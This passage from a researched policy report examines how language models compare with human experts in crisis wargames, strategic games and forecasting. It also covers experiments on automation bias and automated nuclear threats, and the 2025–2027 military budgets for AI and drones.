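The closest later comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), used much newer models, but students instead of experts. It took four simulations that US universities had run with groups of students. Three were about international crises, over Taiwan, the Middle East and the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, received the same briefings and options.

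In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% (Grok 4.1) to 54% (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each choice had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' about 17% to 33% of the time.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex. A simpler possible explanation is that the models chose differently from the students because they had less information. The students discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, whereas the prompt required each model to give its decisions for every country and both rounds in a single answer.

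Every model chose more severe actions from one round to the next, and so did the students, who started at a moderate level. Newer models therefore don't look uniformly more warlike than people in this study. Some of the rise may come from the options the instructors wrote for each round.

The models mostly justified their choices by citing stability, cooperation and economic interest, and seldom in openly adversarial terms. GPT-4o sorted these explanations into categories. However, the largest category, "strategic stability and de-escalation", also covered deterrence and the balance of power, so it could include both an argument for missiles to deter China and an argument for talks to ease tensions with it.

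### Are human players a sound standard?

The players in a wargame risk nothing, while a real president who fires on Chinese vessels could lose soldiers, an election or a city. If fear makes leaders more cautious, experts in a game will be bolder than leaders in a crisis, and so will a model that matches the experts. If stress makes leaders rash, both will be more cautious than leaders. The games can't show which is more likely.

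A human adviser has something to lose in a real crisis, but a language model does not. A comparison in which neither faces consequences may therefore miss a difference that appears only when the human is afraid. Lamparth and colleagues cite a history of American wargames in the 1950s, in which replacing human players with computer models made play more "rational" but also increased nuclear use. The suggested reason was that the computers lacked moral values and empathy.

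Human play is also a weak standard for an adviser because a model that copied people perfectly would copy their biases too. Still, if a model recommends automatic fire much more often than 21 teams of specialists do, a government should treat that as a warning sign and find out why before relying on the model. But to learn whether people or models judge better, researchers need problems that have a correct answer.

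### Predicting an opponent

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple test of whether a player can predict an opponent. A player can exploit any pattern they notice in an opponent's moves, but cannot exploit random moves. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used results from 411 people who had each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 computer programs. Four language models played 20 games against each program under closely matched conditions.

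Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the seven or so programs with fixed habits, mainly because the models found the pattern sooner. People reached a similar win rate given enough rounds. The smaller GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its results got worse as the game went on. No player beat the most complex of these programs more often than chance. In earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 did no better than a random player in a ten-round version, and GPT-4 did worse than people.

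To explain the difference, the researchers had an AI system write simple programs that imitated each player. The program that best fitted the people tracked how often the opponent had made each move. The best programs for the two Gemini models also tracked which move tended to follow which, and the best one for GPT-5.1 tracked more than that. These programs describe the players' choices but may not show how the players reached them.

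This is good evidence that some models are better than ordinary people at finding regularities in an opponent's behaviour, which is part of predicting a rival's reactions. But the opponents were programs that followed fixed rules and had no reason to lie. A government may see a rival mobilise only a few times in a decade, and the rival may deliberately break its own pattern. None of the imitating programs represented the possibility that the opponent was modelling them in return, which a government has to consider when its rival is trying to deceive it.

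Another game, the "beauty contest", tests how many steps ahead a player thinks. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which advanced models guessed about 18, compared with 37 for people.

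The models' guess reflects more steps of reasoning, but more steps do not always make a better forecast. Against people who average 37, the best guess is about 25, which the models would miss by 7 and the people by 12. A model that guessed 0 would have reasoned the furthest, yet it would miss by about 25. An adviser can make the same mistake about a rival government by predicting what a perfectly rational opponent would do when the real one is angry, confused or badly informed.

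### How willing models are to cooperate

Models agree much less about when to trust an opponent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Their scores for depth of reasoning were fairly similar, but their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

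Affonso puts the human cooperation rate at about 37%, but that figure comes from people who played a single round. The models played repeated games, so a closer comparison is the last round, when nobody can punish a betrayal afterwards. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in that round. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth and last.

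Neither rate is more accurate than the human one. A model that cooperates to the end may be giving weight to cooperation itself, and one that defects may have correctly calculated that betrayal no longer carries a penalty. Which model a government should prefer depends on its goals and its opponent.

These tendencies can also change when a developer releases a new version. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%. A ministry that updated its adviser could therefore get a more suspicious or more trusting one without intending to. Opponents may also be surprised, since people who play against language models tend to expect them to be rational and cooperative, according to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM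 opponents in strategic games* (2025).

Smaller models can act like people at the start of a game but less like them as it goes on. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. People usually begin by giving about half of what they have, and give less as they see others holding back. When Teo tested six sizes of the older Qwen 2.5 model, contributions stayed level or rose at every size. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found the same problem in a wider set of small, openly available models. Eight of the eleven models contributed close to what people did in the first round, but none matched how people behaved by the end.

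If large models share this fault, a wargame that looks realistic on its first day may be misleading by its tenth. But the most advanced models may not have it. Teo's models did not react to the approaching end of the game, whereas Gemini 3 Pro clearly did.

### Forecasting wars and other events

Forecasting is the best test of accuracy, because predictions can be checked against what happens. The strongest human competitors are superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

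Researchers often score forecasts by squaring the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A forecaster who gives an attack a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The average over many questions is called the Brier score. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, who scored 0.081 (lower is better). It projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some of the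 test's questions came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, but others concerned share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, raised several objections in its reply, *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the superforecasters had mostly worked alone, although they do better in teams. Many questions were unlike those that decision makers ask. Models could also copy prediction-market prices, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had matched the prices it saw almost perfectly.

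The objection about copying applies to people too. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that reliably beat the market price it was given. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. This is a limitation for governments, because no market prices the contents of a secret intelligence file.

A newer contest, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus in the summer of 2026, avoids the problem of outdated human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters competed against AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In the 2026 contest,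 four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every AI system.

The choice of system matters a great deal. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a government couldn't assume that any model it bought would forecast this well. The best systems are usually specialised ones that search for evidence and combine several models. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the companies, attributes their success largely to how much they can read. One system worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. The forecaster also finds that the systems are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability.

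There is less evidence on war alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested whether models could predict the direction of violence and the number of deaths in regions including the Horn of Africa and the Middle East between 2020 and 2024. Giving them outside information improved some results, particularly for monthly forecasts. But the models' training data may already include accounts of past wars. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not solve this problem. It also cites a finding that models change their forecasts too little when new evidence arrives, which would be dangerous in a crisis that develops over hours.

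These contests also leave out the officials an AI adviser would join or replace. The national security officials in Friedman's study were overwhelmingly overconfident, so a system that forecasts as well as superforecasters would probably beat most of them on public questions a few months ahead. But officials have secret information, and nobody has published a contest in which both the people and the AI systems had it. The contests also cover short periods. The summer Metaculus Cup, in which AI systems took first, second and fifth place, covered four months, while a decision about a preventive attack depends on forecasts over years.

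An adviser also has to predict what would happen if the government acted. That means answering conditional questions, such as "Will the neighbour double its drone force by June if we buy missiles?", as well as ordinary forecasting questions without the "if". According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found around November 2025 that models did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts there thought that AI had improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.

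Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead about cause and effect. Governments tend to buy missiles when they already expect trouble, so purchases may often precede wars that the purchases did not cause. A model that had learned this pattern could correctly predict more wars after purchases and still be wrong about whether a particular purchase would provoke a neighbour. Its answer is hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had chosen differently.

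### Abilities that researchers have barely compared

Forecasting contests partly test three of the five abilities, but they provide little evidence about the other two: weighing costs and odds consistently, and recognizing that one's own arming may look threatening.

Some of Bin Tareaf's games do test consistency. In one, a player offers to share 100 points and the other player accepts or refuses. A refusal normally leaves both with nothing, but Bin Tareaf gave the second player 40 points for refusing. That player should therefore refuse any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models, the only one trained specifically to reason, used the correct cutoff. In a separate test, listing the same two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so stronger models may do much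 better.

People are inconsistent too. For example, they are more willing to take risks after a loss. A fair comparison would give officials and current models the same set of possible wars, change one cost or probability at a time, and count how often each group's support for war moved in the wrong direction. Chupilkin's experiments already provide such cases, but only models have answered them.

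To compare how officials and models handle the security dilemma, researchers could give both the railway problem from the British memorandum of 1903, without listing any options, and count how many of each suggest mutual restraint. They would need to change the countries and the railway, since Jervis's account of the problem may be in the models' training data.

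## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

An AI adviser changes what a government does only if officials act on its advice. Officials who reject the advice despite good reason to trust it show algorithm aversion, and they gain nothing from an accurate forecast of a neighbour's intentions. The opposite is automation bias, in which officials accept the advice too readily and adopt its mistakes.

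Air defence crews have both relied too heavily on automated systems and wrongly rejected them. In 2003, errors by the automated tracking and identification systems of US Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews habitually relied on the automated settings, which made the errors harder to catch. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), examines cases from air defence, civil aviation and Tesla cars, and warns that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

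### Following advice and rejecting it

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this problem, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to compare its wings and tail with a guide. After most answers, a "teammate" made a recommendation, and participants could then change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

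People changed their answer about 23% of the time after receiving advice. For AI advice, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for people with the least, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people come to understand its limits as they learn more.

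The fall at the highest scores is less certain than these figures suggest. The 16% appears to be the rate for a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At that score, the published coefficients imply a rate of about 19%. Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

People followed a human teammate more often than an AI teammate when the teammate had finished its training, but the reverse was true when it was still in training. A defence ministry that labels its new AI adviser "experimental" therefore can't assume that officials will treat it with suspicion.

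People relied on advice slightly more when the task was harder, and less when they had done well in practice. Judging a neighbouring state's intentions is much harder than recognising a tail fin, and officials rarely learn quickly whether they were right, so they might rely more on an AI adviser. But officials also tend to regard themselves as experts. In an experiment at the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI's recommendations were easier to explain, but that people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

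### How future officers compare with civilians

Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same aircraft task in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared these 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets will become officers, but they were not yet using decision-support systems in military operations.

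The comparison used AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. The AI was wrong in only about half of the trials, so when it was wrong, cadets followed its advice about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to the adviser's training. They changed their answers almost twice as often for a fully tested adviser (8.5%) as for one still in training (4.6%), whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Civilians barely distinguished between fully tested advisers and those still in training.

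Cadets and civilians seemed to reject good advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively. Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. This inference is doubtful because the "rejections" probably include many cases where a cadet was already right and had nothing to change. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so a rate of 44% would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The number of trials analysed also roughly matches the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, including rounds where the AI agreed with the person's first answer.

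The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is better supported, but its cause is unclear. In the practice rounds, cadets got 77% of the answers right and civilians only 52%, little better than guessing, so civilians had more reason to defer to an adviser. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. But the civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising aircraft does not depend on familiarity with technology, which is true, but people's willingness to follow an AI's advice may well have changed in that time. The study can't separate the effect of military education from the effects of the three-year gap or the kind of person who applies to West Point.

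More accurate advisers may not reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If an AI adviser forecast as well as the best human forecasters for several years, officials might stop looking for its mistakes. Mistakes would also be harder to check, because the cadets had a guide to the aircraft but officials would have no such guide to the neighbour's intentions.

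More senior officers say their trust in AI is conditional. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, ran a conjoint experiment in October 2023 with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a fine balance of technical, operational and oversight considerations. An earlier commentary by Lushenko (2024), *Trust but verify*, reported that US service members doubted the merits of working alongside AI in a war against a rival of similar strength. These findings describe attitudes, and an officer who expresses doubts in a survey may still accept an AI's recommendation when tired or under pressure.

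Members of a national security council also face social pressure. Experts consulted by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought that AI could broaden a group's discussion by suggesting more options, but could also pull everyone towards its recommendations. One compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, since a junior analyst might hesitate to contradict it. The aircraft experiments can't test these predictions because each person worked alone.

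### Does AI involvement make officials readier to use force?

*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested something much closer to deciding whether to attack than recognising an aircraft. In two survey experiments, US national security experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had.

AI analysis could therefore make a government slower to strike, even if it warns of attack as often as human analysis does. Suppose officials put the chance of an imminent attack at 30% and would strike first if it rose above 60%. A report then puts it at 80%. If they trust the report enough to move their estimate four-fifths of the way towards 80%, they reach 70% and strike. If they move it only halfway because an AI wrote the report, they reach 55% and wait. Their distrust prevents a war if the warning is false, but leaves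 the country exposed if it is true. They would presumably discount a reassuring AI report as well, so distrust would not always favour peace.

For "Bolts from the blue", the political scientist Christopher Whyte ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. He compared crises with no AI, with AI as a support tool, and with AI that had the authority to decide. According to Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, where Whyte works, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge. The school gives no figures for the size of these effects. When AI was only a tactical aid, people behaved much more as they do in ordinary crises.

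Whyte attributes the hesitation to uncertainty about what the system can do, who is in command, and who is morally responsible. An AI adviser that leaves the decision to people raises fewer of these doubts, so it may cause much less hesitation. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that AI made a difference even when it only analysed intelligence, but the two studies measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. People may gather information and debate as usual, yet be less willing to attack on the strength of a machine's report.

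*Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) examined how emergency-management and homeland-security professionals responded to a simulated crisis involving interference by a foreign government, in which the attackers could use AI. The VCU Wilder School describes almost 700 participants from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia, but according to the paper's abstract they came from across the United States. When participants saw AI shaping important events, they became wary of overstepping and less willing to be assertive. They did not react this way when AI was absent or only helped human analysts.

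Training affected how cautious people were. But among participants who thought AI could fully replace their own professional work, the caution disappeared and education did much less to encourage prudent choices. If this pattern also holds for AI advisers, the officials most eager to adopt one may be the least likely to restrain it. A government could choose who works with an adviser as carefully as it chooses the adviser, since training alone might not change enthusiasts' minds.

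### When the rival has the AI

A rival's use of AI can also change how people respond in a crisis. The experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's study thought that an accident in which a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops deserved retaliation more than a similar accident involving only human operators. A government that sends such weapons to a tense border to avoid casualties may therefore face a less forgiving opponent if they cause an accident.

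Simply knowing that a rival has AI may matter less. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* ran crisis games in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. It randomly varied how much AI the rival had and found no observable effect on the players' strategies. The two results are compatible because the experts in the other study were reacting to deaths.

A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to make believable, because the opponent could retaliate. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue that a leader could make the threat believable by handing the launch decision to a computer, which has no fear of retaliation. This is like a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver has to swerve.

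They tested the argument in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. All participants first read a vague version of the warning, then one with an explicit nuclear threat that either left the decision to Vladimir Putin or gave it to an AI system that would launch automatically.

Among 800 members of the public, both kinds of explicit threat worked better than the vague one. The share who thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. Compared with a threat that Putin controlled, an automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and the share strongly opposed to crossing the line from 11% to 20%.

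These people read a scenario stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out that statement. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment surveyed 117 members of Parliament (MPs), and its results were almost the reverse. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% when Putin controlled the weapons and 39.1% when a computer did, which was not a significant difference. Yet support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if the threat was automated.

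The scenario in the experiments also stated that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, which removed a doubt that would matter in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a government could hardly prove it had automated its weapons without revealing the software, and would have every reason to bluff. They think even a modest chance that the claim is true might make an opponent consider backing down.

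### Why a believable threat can deter or provoke

Whether an automated threat deters an opponent depends on what happens if the opponent obeys. Suppose a NATO government values defending Estonia at 30 and avoiding a nuclear strike at 100. With Putin in control, it puts the chance of a strike at 25% if it intervenes and 5% if it stays out. Intervening therefore adds an expected loss of 20, which is less than 30, so the government intervenes. If automation raises the chance of a strike after intervention to 45%, the added expected loss is 40, and the threat deters the government from intervening.

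But an automated system may also launch by mistake. If it raises the chance of a strike to 25% even when the government stays out, intervening adds only 20 to the government's expected loss, and the threat no longer deters. Because the government faces an expected loss of 25 even if it complies, it has a strong reason to disable the system with a cyberattack or a first strike before the system fails. A failed attempt could set off the launch it was meant to prevent, so the temptation depends on how confident the government is that the attack would work.

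In the first experiment, automation raised the British public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points, roughly as much as it raised their estimate of the chance of a deliberate one. By the reasoning above, obeying would have added no more to their safety than it did without automation, yet they were still more inclined to back down. They may have reacted to how frightening the situation was overall. The MPs saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents.

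Wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, provide some evidence of what people do when they think they can disable a rival's nuclear command. In these games, military officers, officials and academics could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system. Many did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with this option launched a nuclear attack. The games involved a flaw in computer security rather than an AI that decided when to launch, but the motive to strike while the opponent can't respond would be similar.

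A government that gives way to a threat may also arm so that it doesn't have to give way again. In the first British experiment, explicit nuclear threats increased public support for a large rise in defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat had no significant further effect on either, perhaps because people were already so alarmed that their views had little room to change. Schwartz and Horowitz could ask the MPs only a few questions and left out defence spending, so the result comes only from members of the public, who do not vote on budgets.

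Building forces that can survive a first strike could make states less tempted to automate. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a partly automated system that could pass launch authority to a junior officer, because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their survivable forces. Horowitz (2026) expects states that are confident in those forces to be less likely to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. Such a build-up could therefore make a crisis safer, unless it alarmed a rival.

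### The missing experiment on budgets and first strikes

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI advice changes the defence budget, deployment or first strike that officials recommend. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg come closest, but they varied who analysed the intelligence, not what the adviser recommended. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how much a language model's tendency to recommend arming, seen in the eight-nation simulation, would affect a real state's forces.

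The effect of AI advice on military spending depends heavily on how much it influences officials. Suppose that a defence staff would keep spending level and an AI adviser recommends a 10% increase. If officials move a quarter of the way towards its figure, spending rises by 2.5%, which might go unnoticed. If this happened every year for ten years, spending would be 28% higher. If officials ignored the adviser, or if the finance ministry routinely cut the request back to the existing level, the model's tendency to recommend more would have no effect. The aircraft experiments don't show how far officials would move, because a person who changes one answer about a wing shape may treat a budget quite differently.

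Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would describe to officials a neighbour that is fielding AI-run drones, then ask each official to propose a budget and choose between waiting, deploying troops and striking first. The officials would then read a recommendation and revise their answers. Half the recommendations would favour arming and half restraint. For each recommendation, the researchers would tell some officials that an AI wrote it and others that human staff did. This would separate the effect of the advice from the effect of its source. It would also show whether officials accept hawkish advice more readily than dovish advice, as Kahneman and Renshon's work on human bias would predict.

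Such a study would need about 360 officials in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share who recommend buying more weapons. That is roughly the number Whyte recruited, but six times the number of MPs who answered the survey on nuclear threats.

A second version should use groups, since governments make decisions about budgets and wars in meetings. The European Leadership Network (2026) has built a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis to study how human and machine biases interact. A similar exercise could include an AI adviser whose recommendations the researchers control, to test whether its view spreads through the group, as the Carnegie Endowment's experts fear, or whether one sceptical minister can stop it.

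## What military budgets show so far

Military budgets show what governments decided when real money was at stake, which experiments on officials or AI models cannot show. If AI is changing how much states arm, it should eventually affect how much they spend, or at least what they buy.

### World spending in 2025

SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, put world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion (SIPRI 2026). This was 2.9% more than in 2024 after inflation and equal to 2.5% of world output, the highest share since 2009. Spending rose by 14% in Europe and by 8.1% in Asia and Oceania. It fell by 7.5% in the United States, mainly because the country approved no new military aid for Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor. Outside the United States, spending grew by 9.2%.

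SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) attributes the growth to wars, insecurity and long-term spending targets, and does not list AI among the reasons. Taiwan's spending rose by 14% as China's military exercises around the island intensified. Pakistan ordered aircraft and missiles from China after its conflict with India in May 2025. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to aim for 5% of national output by 2035, and the United States pressed its allies in Europe and Asia to spend more.

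This is only weak evidence that AI had no effect, because SIPRI's totals include salaries, pensions and fuel and have no separate line for AI. The timing is a little more informative, because spending began rising well before today's AI systems. World spending has risen for 11 years in a row and China's for 31. China spent 62% more in 2025 than in 2016, but its budget roughly kept pace with its economy, staying at about 1.7% of national output. We might expect a government alarmed by a rival's AI to spend a larger share of output on its forces, although it could also shift money within the same total.

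### What the United States has requested and approved

For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the Trump administration requested $1.45 trillion for the Department of Defense. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) reports that this was 44% more than Congress enacted for the previous year. The administration wanted $350 billion of it to come from a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority.

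The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $102.5 billion of that $350 billion to new technology and autonomy:

| Purpose | Request ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure for AI | 46.0 |
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones and other uncrewed systems | 14.4 |
| Logistics for autonomous forces | 13.5 |
| Software and testing that let autonomous systems work together | 4.5 |
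| Personnel, training and exercises | 4.3 |
| Classified "AI-enabled deterrence" | 2.4 |
| Other AI projects | 0.5 |

The $102.5 billion is about 7% of the department's request. AI and the software that coordinates machines account for just over half of that sum, or less than 4% of the request. Much of the rest would buy training, shipping containers, interceptors and drones, and a drone that a person steers by radio needs little AI.

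Congress has approved hardly any of this. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would receive most of the drone money, but the regular budget request included only $1 billion for it, and committees in both chambers backed that amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee later released a draft that moved some of the reconciliation requests into the regular budget. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the draft contains $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the group.

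The rest depends on a $350 billion bill that will probably not pass. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’* reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, ruled out the full sum and suggested about $100 billion. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. In late November, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that Congress had not agreed on a total for defence and that temporary funding would run out on 11 December.

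The outcome could affect the world figures. If the United States spent the full $102.5 billion in one year, this would equal 3.6% of SIPRI's total for world military spending, more than that total grew in 2025. The $6.2 billion in the Senate draft equals about 0.2%, too little to noticeably change the total.

Comparable figures for other countries are much harder to find. SIPRI puts total military spending in 2025 at $336 billion for China, $190 billion for Russia, $84 billion for Ukraine and $559 billion for NATO's European members, but doesn't estimate how much of this went on AI. Russia classified about 79% of its national defence budget that year. Any claim that one of these countries is outspending another on military AI therefore relies on assumptions about spending that is classified or not broken down.

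### New money or new labels

The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, up more than 24,000% from the $225.9 million it received in 2026. This is the most dramatic American figure, but it is misleading as a measure of new spending because the group has taken over older work, including the Replicator drone programme (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026). A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" oversight of all the department's uncrewed systems, from procurement to training.

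Figures for the whole department give a fairer comparison. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons for 2026. For 2027 it sought almost $75 billion, about 4.5 times the combined 2026 total, but part of the increase comes from adding logistics and munitions to the category.

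The group would also have up to five years to spend the $53.6 billion from the reconciliation bill. Spread evenly, that is $10.7 billion a year, less than the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in 2026. Later budgets could add more money, but officials described some of the reconciliation requests as one-time increases.

The figure for AI computing is uncertain too. In its overview, the Pentagon requests $46 billion for infrastructure, while the Congressional Research Service lists an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal" at $29.5 billion. The Service's figure excludes operating and construction costs, which may explain some of the gap. Some of the money would replace scattered processor clusters that the department already owns, so not all of it would add computing power.

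The planned Autonomous Warfare Command raises the same question of whether a new name means more weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. It would be the first new US military command since Space Command in 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). Two months later the Pentagon issued a memo with deadlines for setting it up (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Pentagon wants to choose a leader by early January and establish the command by October 2027, but support in Congress looks doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Start-up money is supposed to come from the same reconciliation bill (Myers, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s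 new autonomous command*, 2026).

According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office preparing the command will probably stay small, and the army, navy and air force will keep most of the money for buying weapons. The United States could therefore create the command without adding drones, and it doesn't need the command to buy many more. A foreign government might still treat the announcement as evidence of a build-up and arm in response.

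### Buying AI and fearing a rival's AI

A government may buy AI because it is useful or because a rival has it. Only the second reason is a reaction to a threat, and American officials have mostly given other reasons for the drone spending. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. Hegseth wrote in June that adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems a year, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs*. That is a reason to fear how many drones rivals can make, whether or not those drones contain much AI.

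When Hegseth announced the command, he said that "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" had spread low-cost precision weapons. In his memo, described in Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), he argues that cheap, precise, mass-produced weapons now threaten expensive aircraft, ships and vehicles. In both cases AI is at most one cause among several.

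The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy comes closest to naming a rival's AI as the reason to spend. In it, the Department of War (2026) calls the shift to AI-enabled warfare a "race" and tells the military to build on its lead over adversaries. This fits the theory that states in a close race spend more because each hopes to win. But the department describes the United States as ahead, so the strategy is poor evidence of the fear of falling behind that drives preventive attacks.

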